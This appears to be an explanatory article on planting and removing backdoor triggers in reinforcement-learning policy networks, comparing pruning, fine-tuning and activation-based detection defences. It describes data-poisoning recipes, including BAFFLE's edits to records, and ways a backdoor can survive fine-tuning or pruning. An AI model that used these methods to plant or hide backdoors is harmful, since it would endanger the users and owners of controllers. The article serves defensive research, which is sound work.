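# Removing backdoor triggers from policy networks by pruning neurons and cleaning activations

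## What is a backdoored policy network, and what would it mean to remove the trigger?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Security researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a small patch in a picture switches the label to one the attacker chose. Policy networks, which choose actions, can also have backdoors. For example, a network that steers a car can keep to its lane on every test drive but leave the road when someone puts a particular sticker on a sign. The owner of such a network would usually rather repair it than train a new one, and several proposed repairs delete neurons, reset them, or clean the signals that pass through them.

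### The network

Reinforcement learning trains an agent using rewards. At each step the agent gets an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. The policy network, or actor, is the neural network that maps an observation to an action or to a distribution over actions. In Half-Cheetah, a standard test in which a two-dimensional simulated robot has to run forward as fast as it can, the observation is 17 numbers (positions, angles and speeds of the body parts) and the action is six numbers, the torques on six joints. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

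The computation runs through a few layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and applies a fixed function to z. The result for a given observation is the neuron's activation. With the ReLU function, max(0, z), the activation is exactly zero whenever z is negative. With tanh, which maps z into the range from −1 to 1, the activation is almost never exactly zero, so it is less clear what counts as a silent neuron.

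These networks are tiny by current standards. *Policy Networks*, part of the documentation for the common reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, gives a default of two layers of 64 neurons for PPO and two layers of 256 for SAC, both popular algorithms that learn by acting. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reimplements the leading algorithms for learning from recorded data, and the actors whose sizes it lists have two or three layers of 256. A Half-Cheetah policy with two layers of 256 has 512 hidden neurons and about 72,000 parameters. Some networks are larger, such as the actors in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which have four layers of 512.

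What the last layer produces depends on the kind of action. In an Atari game the actions are discrete, one per joystick move or button, and the network gives each a score that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Robot torques are continuous, and the standard choice there is a Gaussian policy. For each component of the action the network outputs a mean μ(s), often together with a standard deviation σ(s), and the agent draws its action from the normal distribution with those parameters:

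$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(s), \sigma(s)^2)$$

The randomness is mostly useful for training. At test time, many implementations take the mean, as does *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for goal-reaching tasks, which also fixes the variance at one. Some algorithms output a single action instead of a distribution. In both cases, continuous policies are more sensitive than discrete ones to small changes inside the network. A small disturbance in an Atari network often doesn't change which button scores highest, but in a robot controller almost any change to a neuron that feeds μ(s) changes the torque a little.

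### How poisoned data plants a trigger

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy by two conditions. Write π^bd for the backdoored policy, π^cl for a clean one, π^tar for the behaviour the attacker wants, and f(x) for the observation x with the trigger added. Then

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f(x)).$$

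The first condition hides the backdoor during ordinary testing. The trigger can be a change to a single observation, such as a 3×3 patch of pixels, or a sequence of events over several steps, such as an opponent's moves in a game.

An attacker who controls the whole training process can easily satisfy both conditions, but offline reinforcement learning lets an attacker do so with far less control. It trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without acting in the environment, which is useful when trial and error on the real system is expensive or dangerous. Each record holds an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Often one group records the data and another trains on them, so an attacker may only need to edit a file.

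Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this in *BAFFLE*, which a later attack paper, *UBA-ORL* (2026), credits as the first backdoor of this kind in the offline setting. They first trained a deliberately bad policy by running an ordinary offline algorithm on the clean data with its objective reversed, to minimize return. Then they picked 10% of the records at random and changed three things in each. They wrote the trigger into the observation, replaced the recorded action with the one the bad policy would take, and set the reward to a value higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset. A policy trained on this data learns the task from the untouched 90% and learns to take the bad action when the trigger is present, because the altered records give that action a high reward. For the robots, the trigger was three velocity readings set to their median values, and for a simulated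 car it was a white 4×4 patch in the corner of a 48×48 camera image.

Gong and colleagues trained policies on the poisoned data with nine offline algorithms in each of four tasks. The table gives average falls in normalised return. In the clean column, the fall is relative to policies trained on clean data; in the other two, it is relative to the same poisoned policies when no trigger appears.

| Task | Observation and action | Clean loss | Trigger on every 50th step | Trigger for 20 steps in a row |
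|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 11 numbers, 3 torques | 9.6% | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 17 numbers, 6 torques | 0.3% | 12.9% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 17 numbers, 6 torques | 3.0% | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane (lane keeping) | colour image, 2 controls | 0.7% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

Gong and colleagues tested whether the odd readings alone could have upset the policies by showing the trigger to policies trained on clean data. With the trigger on every 20th step, those policies lost 3.3% on average, against 27.4% for the poisoned ones, so most of the damage comes from the backdoor. The losses varied widely. On Hopper, one algorithm (an offline version of SAC) produced a policy that barely hopped even without the trigger. Its return was 496, while most of the others passed 3,000, so it had little return to lose. By contrast, a policy trained by behavioural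 cloning fell from 3,544 to 699.

Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, so the bad actions alone must have planted the backdoor there. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied behavioural cloning separately and also found that simple edits to a set of demonstrations plant a working backdoor.

A trigger can look ordinary. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, call a trigger in-distribution when it falls within the range of data the environment normally produces but depends on conditions that almost never occur naturally. Their example in the Atari game Breakout is a single missing tile in the wall, where the rules would never leave a gap. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, built a similar trigger for robots by setting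 one sensor reading to its 95th percentile without changing the readings it normally moves with. Each reading is still within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, so a filter that checks each reading separately will miss the trigger.

### What the defender has

The defender here has the network's weights and some clean trajectories, but may not have a simulator and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one. A firm that buys a trained controller for a machine is in roughly this position. It has the controller's weights and logs of the machine running normally, but a faithful simulation of the machine may not exist.

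Many published defences also assume access to the environment or a model of it. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) detects backdoors by running an optimisation in many randomised copies of the environment at once. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes backdoors from a finished policy but needs a clean environment. Vyas and colleagues give the defender the weights and the original, unmodified environment. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the defender cannot see the weights but has a clean environment for testing. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) plans with a simulator or a model of the environment.

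Other work relies on recordings. In *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which deals with controllers for mobile phone networks, the defender collects a limited number of clean runs (2,048 states by default) in a trusted setting, but cannot see inside the policy and so cannot work on its neurons. Yu and colleagues consider a situation fairly close to that of the firm with the logs. Their defender has the final policy and estimates normal behaviour from old execution logs or a little interaction, but lacks the resources to retrain.

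The missing simulator matters because measuring a policy's return requires running the policy. Without a simulator, the only way to find out how much a repair has lowered the return is to run the repaired controller on the real machine. Even researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which studies learning without interaction, tend to have an environment available. Jackson and colleagues point out that many papers in the field report results after extensive tuning in the environment, often without stating how much.

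Four kinds of repair are available. Pruning deletes neurons by fixing their output at zero, and its best-known version, fine-pruning, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Neuron re-initialization resets the weights of suspect neurons and retrains the network, in some versions inside a simulator, so that it can use those neurons again. Fine-tuning keeps every neuron and retrains the whole network on clean data. Activation sanitization corrects the observations or internal signals while the policy runs, without changing the weights.

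Gong and colleagues tried fine-tuning the policies for a tenth of the original training time on the clean records that the poisoned records had replaced, which the policies had never seen. Performance with the trigger present changed by only 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in the four tasks. This is plausibly because clean data contain no trigger, so retraining does little to change the response to it. Their attempts to detect the backdoor also mostly failed. Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network, flagged two of the 36 poisoned policies, one on Walker2D and one on Carla-Lane.

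### Measuring a repair

A repair can change how the network responds to the trigger, but it can't stop the attacker from putting the sticker on the sign. The natural goal is for the repaired policy to treat a triggered observation as a clean policy would. This is slightly less strict than requiring the trigger to have no effect, given the 3.3% loss among clean policies.

Three measures track progress towards it. Clean return is the total reward the policy collects without the trigger, averaged over many episodes (100 in Gong and colleagues' tests). Triggered return is the same thing with the trigger present. To compare tasks, Gong and colleagues put both on a scale where 0 is the return R_min of their worst policy and 1 is the return R_max of the best clean one:

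$$R' = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

The attack success rate is the share of triggered steps on which the policy takes the attacker's action. This is easy to count when actions are discrete, such as button presses. Continuous actions almost never match the target exactly, so *UNIDOOR* (2025), an attack that handles both kinds, defines the attacker's goal for continuous actions as minimizing the distance to the target action. Computing a success rate then requires choosing how close an action must be to count as a hit, and the rate depends on that choice. In the poisoning scheme of Gong and colleagues, the bad action differs from state to state, so there is no single target, and they report only returns.

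Triggered return and attack success rate have to be read alongside clean return. Zhao and colleagues reran the BAFFLE attack on a Hopper dataset with the offline algorithm CQL and got a triggered return of 29, which on its own suggests a strong backdoor. But the clean return was 951, where an unpoisoned policy reaches about 2,000, so the poisoning had badly damaged the policy even without the trigger. Defenders can be misled in the same way, because a repair that wrecks the network also lowers the attack success rate. A more basic problem is that measuring triggered return or attack success rate requires someone who planted the trigger and can switch it on, so the firm with the logs can compute neither.

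Return also behaves differently from a classifier's accuracy. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a wrong torque moves the robot and so changes every later observation. The robot may recover in a few steps, or it may end up on its back in a posture the training data never covered. In the robot tasks in the table above, a trigger on every 50th step and a trigger for 20 steps in a row both cover 20 of 1,000 steps, but the unbroken run reduced return two to four times as much. If each bad step lost only its own reward, the loss would be around 2%.

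The effect of a short trigger on the return varies a good deal, even between two attempts at the same experiment. On Half-Cheetah with CQL, a 20-step trigger cut the return from 4,700 to 1,710 in Gong and colleagues' test, but only from 4,695 to 4,576 in Zhao and colleagues' rerun. The rerun's 2.5% loss is about the return the robot would normally collect in 20 steps. With the trigger on every tenth step, the two papers report similar returns (3,048 and 2,944), so the poisoned policies were probably much alike and the difference lies in whether the robot got going again after the burst. The return measured under the trigger when testing a defense would vary in the same way. In the rerun, a backdoor that fired on all 20 steps would hardly change the return.

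## How does fine-pruning work, and why did it succeed on image classifiers?

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced fine-pruning as a repair for networks that someone else was paid to train. In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a training set to a cloud service and gets back a classifier. The service is the attacker and controls all of the training. The customer has the returned weights and some clean examples that the service never saw, which is close to what the firm with the machine logs has.

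Liu and colleagues rebuilt three backdoors from earlier work. A face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. A spoken-digit recognizer answered one digit too high when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic sign detector misread signs with a Post-it note on them. All three were convolutional networks with ReLU activations. In these networks, a "neuron" is a channel, meaning a filter that slides across the input and produces a map of outputs, so pruning one neuron deletes one map.

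### The algorithm

1. Run the clean examples through the network and record the mean activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the neuron with the lowest mean and measure accuracy on the clean examples again.
3. Keep pruning in increasing order of mean activation until clean accuracy has fallen past a set threshold (4% in the 2018 tests).
4. Retrain the remaining network briefly on the clean examples, at a low learning rate.

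Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because pruning has more effect in the later layers. The retraining took a few minutes on fast hardware, while training a large network from scratch can take days. For a controller, clean return replaces clean accuracy in step 3, and the firm with the logs can't measure it without running the machine.

Fine-pruning relies on spare capacity, as a classifier usually has far more neurons than its task needs. Gu and colleagues, who devised the Post-it attack, had already noticed that triggered images activate neurons that clean images do not. Pruning from the least active neuron upwards goes through roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally,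 it reaches neurons that the task needs, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops.

In the three networks, attack success collapsed once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, while clean accuracy stayed close to its starting value. These layers had far more neurons than the task needed. The defender can't see this collapse without the trigger, so she can only prune as much as possible without losing too much accuracy and hope that the backdoor neurons are removed before the useful ones.

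### Why retraining alone can fail

Fine-tuning on clean data looks like the simpler repair, and the reason it can fail shows up in a network with two hidden neurons. Let x be an ordinary feature of the input, and let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, w x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 5t - 1), \qquad y = v h_1 - h_2,$$

with w = 1 and v = 2. On a clean input with x = 1, the first neuron outputs 1, the second outputs max(0, −1) = 0, and y = 2. With the trigger, the second neuron outputs 4 and y = −2.

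The next step is to fine-tune on that clean input. Suppose the correct output is 2.5 and the loss is half the squared error. The error is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The gradient is −0.5 × h₁ = −0.5 for v and −0.5 × v × x = −1 for w, so one step with learning rate 0.1 raises v to 2.05, w to 1.1 and the clean output to 2.255.

Every gradient for the second neuron is zero. The gradient of its outgoing weight is the error times h₂, which is 0, and the gradients of its incoming weight and its constant are multiplied by the slope of the ReLU at −1, which is also 0. Fine-tuning therefore leaves all three numbers as the attacker set them, and the trigger still subtracts 4 from the output. The triggered output is now 2.255 − 4 = −1.745, and if fine-tuning continues until the clean output reaches its target of 2.5, the triggered output is −1.5.

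The second neuron has a mean clean activation of zero, so pruning removes it first, which makes the triggered output equal the clean one. Fine-tuning can then correct the small remaining error.

The argument simplifies real networks. It requires a neuron that is silent on every clean example, not just quiet on average. Even if a silent neuron's own weights don't change, its inputs can drift, because retraining also changes the earlier layers, which feed other neurons too. Weight decay, a common training option, shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including those of silent neurons. A tanh neuron also has no region where its slope is exactly zero. The argument might explain why fine-tuning did so little to repair the poisoned policies of Gong and colleagues, but only if those policies have silent trigger neurons.

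### The 2018 results

The table gives attack success rates for the three backdoors. Pruning alone means stopping after step 3.

| Network | No repair | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Speech recognition | 0.770 | 0.13 | 0.435 | 0.020 |
| Traffic signs | 0.991 | 0.35 | 0.921 | 0.288 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%. The attack success rates for traffic signs aren't comparable with the others because any wrong answer counts as a success, and the rate is the share of clean accuracy lost when the Post-it note is present.

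Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor completely, which the zero-gradient argument doesn't predict. On speech and traffic signs, fine-tuning left much of the backdoor in place, as expected.

Fine-pruning probably succeeded on these classifiers mostly for two reasons. Their layers were so wide that pruning could remove two-thirds of the neurons without much harm, and the triggers looked unlike anything in the clean data, so training encoded them largely in separate neurons. Classifiers also tolerate small disturbances that would change a robot's torques, because they only need to score the correct class highest. A control policy with 64 neurons per layer may have none of these advantages.

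### When clean and triggered behaviour share neurons

Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls the training can defeat pruning by making the network learn the task and the backdoor in the same small set of neurons, while the rest stay inactive for both. Pruning by activity then removes only neurons that do nothing. On the face network, attack success stayed high until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor attack.

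Fine-tuning should do better here, since clean data activate the shared neurons, so their weights change. Fine-pruning left this attack with success rates of 0.000 for faces, 0.000 for speech and 0.366 for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone works equally well, but for speech they report a success rate of 0.520 with fine-tuning and 0.000 with fine-pruning. Their explanation that pruning removes only useless neurons in this case doesn't account for the gap.

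Fine-tuning can change a neuron that serves both the task and the backdoor without removing the backdoor. If the two-neuron network had only its first neuron, and that neuron computed max(0, wx − 3t), pruning it would destroy the task. Fine-tuning would change w, but the gradient for the weight on t is proportional to t, which is zero in all clean data, so that weight would stay at −3.

Clean and backdoor behavior can also share neurons without an attacker planning it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, against an attack that leaves all training labels correct. It pruned neurons in the next-to-last layer, starting with those that fired least on clean samples, and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Attack success didn't change in three of the settings and fell by at most 28 points in the others, and that largest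 drop had a standard error of 27 points. The paper's explanation is that the network had to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already used. The test left out fine-tuning, so it is stronger evidence against pruning by activity than against fine-pruning as a whole.

### Other ways of choosing the neurons

If mean activation is unreliable, a defender can look for another sign of a backdoor neuron. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used sensitivity to changes in a neuron's parameters. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most hurt performance on clean images. Backdoored classifiers made more errors than a clean one after these changes, and most of the errors were predictions of the attacker's chosen class, even though the images contained no trigger.

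Adversarial neuron pruning turns this into a selection rule. It gives each of the n neurons a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big].$$

Here L is the loss on clean data, w and b are the weights and constants, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's mask. The first term favors masks that keep the network accurate. The second favors masks that keep it accurate even when the worst perturbations δ and ξ, each of size at most ε, are applied to every neuron at once. The algorithm alternates between one step that worsens the perturbations and one that improves the masks, 2,000 times in the main experiments. It then prunes the neurons whose mask is below 0.2, without retraining. Pruning sets a neuron's weights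 to zero but keeps its constant, so a pruned neuron can still pass on a fixed value.

Wu and Wang's explanation is that the perturbation pushes a silent backdoor neuron above zero on clean inputs. This requires the neuron to be fairly close to its threshold already. In the two-neuron network, with their usual setting of ε = 0.4, the second neuron's sum can rise only from −1 to −0.6, so the neuron stays silent, its mask gets no gradient, and the method misses it. In a deep network, the perturbations of earlier layers add up and make such a neuron easier to activate. They add up less in a policy with two hidden layers.

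Wu and Wang tested adversarial neuron pruning on ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reduced the average success rate of six backdoor attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%. Fine-pruning reduced it to 21.3%, and fine-tuning, at the lower of two learning rates, reduced it to 12.4%. Adversarial neuron pruning also lost the least clean accuracy, 1.5 points.

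Some of the smaller experiments matter more for control:

- On ResNet-18, removing about 5% of the neurons was enough. MobileNet-V2, a network built to be small, lost a lot of accuracy beyond that point.
- In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced attack success to 0.43% with 99% clean accuracy. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and accuracy at 92%. Small control policies are often made entirely of fully connected layers.
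- A harder search for the worst perturbation can backfire. With ε = 0.4 and one search step, attack success against a blended trigger, a pattern mixed faintly into the whole image, was 0.46%. With ten steps it was 31%, because too many neurons looked suspicious.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, needed no clean data at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A neuron that turns a tiny patch into a large signal should have a high one. For each neuron k in a layer they computed the largest magnification σ(W_k) that its incoming weights allow, and pruned it if

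$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u s,$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer, and u is 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on a larger dataset, Tiny ImageNet. For a fully connected neuron the score is simply the length of its weight vector. The trigger neuron in the two-neuron network scores 5 and the task neuron 1, so this rule ranks them correctly where adversarial neuron pruning saw nothing.

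Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 39.3% after fine-pruning, 18.2% after adversarial neuron pruning and 2.8% after their own method. The average for adversarial neuron pruning is high mostly because one attack kept a success rate of 86%, while the other six averaged 7%. The best u was about 9 for one architecture and 3 to 4 for most of the others.

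Other rules use z, the number a neuron computes before its activation function. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues found that z follows roughly the same bell curve for clean and triggered images in an ordinary neuron, but forms a separate hump for each group in a backdoor neuron. Someone who still has the poisoned training data can detect the humps by measuring entropy, which is lower for a two-humped distribution than for a single bell curve of the same variance.

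A defender with only clean data can sometimes use batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales signals and stores their mean and variance from training. If the training data were poisoned, the stored values of a backdoor neuron include triggered inputs. In the two-neuron network, with one training example in ten triggered, the second neuron's stored mean would be −0.5, while clean data give −1. For each neuron, Zheng and colleagues measured the mismatch between the clean statistics (μ, σ) and the stored ones (μ̃, σ̃) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

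$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

They then pruned the outliers in each layer. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was then between 0.6% and 7.0% across seven attacks, and for some attacks ten clean images were enough. The rule needs stored batch-normalisation statistics, so it can't be used on a plain fully connected policy like the Stable-Baselines3 defaults, which has no batch normalisation.

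The two Zheng papers report conflicting results for fine-pruning against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Both start from a clean accuracy of 94.17% and an attack success of 99.62%, but one reports an attack success of 3.24% after the repair and the other reports 90.92%. The second figure is probably a misprint, since it matches the clean accuracy after the repair in the first paper.

*Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) uses a reinforcement learning agent to choose which neurons to prune from a backdoored image classifier. The paper's term "pruning policy" refers to the agent's choices, not to the network being pruned. The agent's reward rises when a deletion damages the backdoor and falls when it damages clean performance. To compute that reward, the method first reconstructs the trigger with Neural Cleanse, which mostly failed on the poisoned policies of Gong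 and colleagues. Li and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting each neuron in a backdoored ResNet-18. Some deletions hurt both the clean task and the backdoor, so this network also had shared neurons.

### How well pruning has held up

Larger comparisons don't support the steady progress that the newer rules seem to show in the papers that introduced them. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran 122,236 experiments on sixteen repair methods and found that most newer ones gave no substantial improvement over two early ones.

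In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) then tested a new pruning method against older ones in 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning ratio. Their method learns a mask together with its inverse. The mask is meant to remove the backdoor and keep the task, and the inverse is meant to do the opposite. The table gives median results, in percentages, with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. FT-SAM is a recent fine-tuning method. The last column is 0 when the repaired network classifies triggered images correctly again.

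| Method | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy | Failure to recover triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 58.5 / 56.9 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |

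Fine-pruning reduces attack success more than adversarial neuron pruning does at every data size, the reverse of what Wu and Wang found on ResNet-18. Dunnett and colleagues report that the performance of adversarial neuron pruning varies a lot with the architecture and the attack, which would explain the difference. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM outperforms all the pruning methods at reducing attack success and improving recovery, with no loss of clean accuracy. With two images per class, it lowers clean accuracy by 19%, so pruning is still worth considering when clean data are scarce.

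The last column matters most for a controller. After fine-pruning with 100 images per class, median attack success is 12.4%, but the recovery score is only 36.7. The classifier no longer assigns many triggered images to the attacker's class but still misclassifies them. A robot that has stopped taking the attacker's action may also take some other bad action.

Scale is another problem. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they ran a selection of defences themselves, only one worked on ImageNet-1K, and it acts before training. The others either left the backdoor in place or badly damaged the classifier. Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning weren't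 in the selection, so the result is only indirect evidence about them. There is less evidence about networks that aren't convolutional. Dunnett and colleagues tried their masks on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack success rate fell below 7% for two attacks but stayed between 67% and 73% for a third.

Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning are still used as baselines in 2026. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies both to the adapter module of models that take images and text. Its version of fine-pruning tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95% and keeps the largest that lowers clean performance by no more than 2.5%, which is almost the same stopping rule as in 2018. *TARE* (2026) uses much the same rule for adversarial neuron pruning, with a limit of two points of accuracy. When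 the *TARE* experiments instead pruned a fixed 20% of neurons, the method removed the backdoor from five of eight models and destroyed two.

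## Do small control networks contain neurons that serve only the trigger?

Fine-pruning works when some neurons serve the trigger and not the task. Liu and colleagues could pick out such neurons by eye from a plot of average activations in a backdoored image classifier. A robot controller with two layers of 256 neurons has far fewer neurons to divide between the trigger and the task, and it isn't obvious that training would separate them. Research on backdoored agents offers some evidence on this, but it often treats any neuron that reacts to the trigger as a backdoor neuron, even though the task may need that neuron too.

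### Difference, exclusivity and necessity

The weakest claim about a neuron is that its activity differs when the trigger is present. An experimenter can test this by showing the policy the same states with and without the trigger and comparing the neuron's outputs. Almost any policy whose input includes a trigger such as a sticker will have neurons that react to it, even if the policy has no backdoor. The experiment therefore also needs a policy trained on clean data, and only a reaction beyond that policy's is evidence of a backdoor.

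Exclusivity means that the neuron is active only when the trigger is present. This can be tested by running the policy on many varied clean states and checking whether any of them activate the neuron. These must include rare states, because a neuron that helps a robot recover from a stumble looks exactly like a trigger neuron in recordings where the robot never stumbles.

A neuron is necessary for the backdoor if deleting it stops the backdoor. Recording activations cannot establish this, so the experimenter has to prune the neuron and measure attack success, triggered return and clean return. A fair test also compares the results with those from pruning the same number of other neurons. A tanh neuron's usual output may be far from zero, so holding it at its clean average does less incidental damage than pruning, which sets it to zero.

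Even in the two-neuron network that showed why fine-tuning can fail, a neuron can be exclusive to the trigger without being necessary for the backdoor. The trigger neuron in that network subtracted 4 and moved the output from 2 to −2. Suppose a car steers right when the output is positive and left when it is negative, and that the network also has an exact copy of the trigger neuron, so the triggered output is −6. Both trigger neurons are inactive on clean inputs, so both are exclusive. Deleting either one leaves the output at −2 and the car still steers left, so neither is necessary when tested alone, although deleting both removes the backdoor. If the output were a steering angle, deleting one copy would change the angle from −6 to −2, and the attack success rate would depend on the cut-off for a hit.

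*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoored language models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but detection accuracy was a poor guide to which features caused the triggered behaviour, a switch of language. Interventions revealed the difference. Deleting selected features suppressed the switch, and activating trigger-linked features pushed clean prompts into the target language. This is a good reason not to infer from recorded activity alone that a neuron is necessary for a backdoor. However, these models are vastly larger than a robot controller and the features aren't single neurons, so the result provides little evidence about where a small policy keeps its backdoor.

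### The lava-crossing study

The 2024 study by Vyas and colleagues is the most detailed examination of a small backdoored agent's internals. The agent crosses a grid to reach a green goal square, and a wall of lava with one safe gap blocks the way. An extra row of three lava squares lies elsewhere on the grid, and the layout changes every episode. The agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The trigger is the cross formed when the extra row lines up with the main wall. During training, the attacker rewarded the agent for walking into the lava when the cross was in view, using a reward that mimicked the one for reaching the goal.

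Vyas and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, one clean and one backdoored, for 60 million frames each. Both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. The researchers then recorded the activations of the actor's 256 neurons over 1,000 episodes with the goal in view, which gave 3,682 samples, and 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view, which gave 3,219. These recordings come from the backdoored agent, according to *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a summary of the work on the blog Bentham's Gaze.

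For each neuron they ran a Mann–Whitney U test. This ranks all the samples by the neuron's activation and checks whether samples from one situation tend to rank higher than samples from the other. The neurons fell into three groups:

- Some had clearly different distributions in the two situations.
- Some had a statistically significant difference but nearly the same distribution and median.
- Some had no significant difference at all.

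Activations also tended to spread more widely with the trigger in view than with the goal in view.

The middle group is expected with this many samples. With 3,682 samples in one set and 3,219 in the other, a neuron reaches significance at the 5% level if a random trigger sample outranks a random goal sample about 51.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The samples also come in runs of three or four from the same episode, so they aren't independent and the test overstates significance. Only the strongly affected neurons matter much for pruning.

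Even for those neurons, the study's statistical comparison shows only that activity differs between the trigger, a lava cross, and the goal, a green square. Those two objects would probably produce different activity in an agent with no backdoor too. The researchers had a clean agent but didn't report the same comparison for it. A pair of heatmaps compares whole episodes with and without the trigger, but they show averages, which can't reveal whether a neuron is silent on every clean state. Showing that a neuron serves only the trigger would require recordings from the rest of the task, such as when the agent walks along the lava wall or looks for the gap. The researchers also didn't delete any neurons, so they didn't test whether the backdoor needs them. The agent chooses among a few discrete moves, so the study has no bearing on how a torque controller would behave.

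### A detector that doesn't need trigger neurons

Vyas and colleagues used the differences to build a detector that learns only from clean data. They recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and set a normal range for each neuron, for instance from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its activations. While the agent runs, the detector counts the activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold. The researchers tested nine versions, combining three low percentiles with three high ones, and tried 80 thresholds for each.

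The best version used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It caught 92% of the triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines the share of triggered episodes caught with the share of alarms that are correct). This result is less useful to a defender than it looks. The score applies only when clean and triggered episodes are about equally common. If one episode in a thousand contained the trigger, about 97% of the alarms would be false. Also, 0.94 is the best score from 720 settings, and the researchers could identify the best setting only because they had triggered episodes to test on. A defender could still set the threshold from clean data by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, and most of the nine versions did well across thresholds, so not knowing the best setting might make little difference.

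The detector doesn't need any neurons that serve only the trigger. The normal range is set so that about 4% of clean activations fall outside it, which is two to three of the 64 neurons at a typical step. The detector only needs the trigger to push noticeably more neurons out of range at once, and these can be neurons that serve the task the rest of the time. Its success is therefore no evidence that pruning would work on the same agent.

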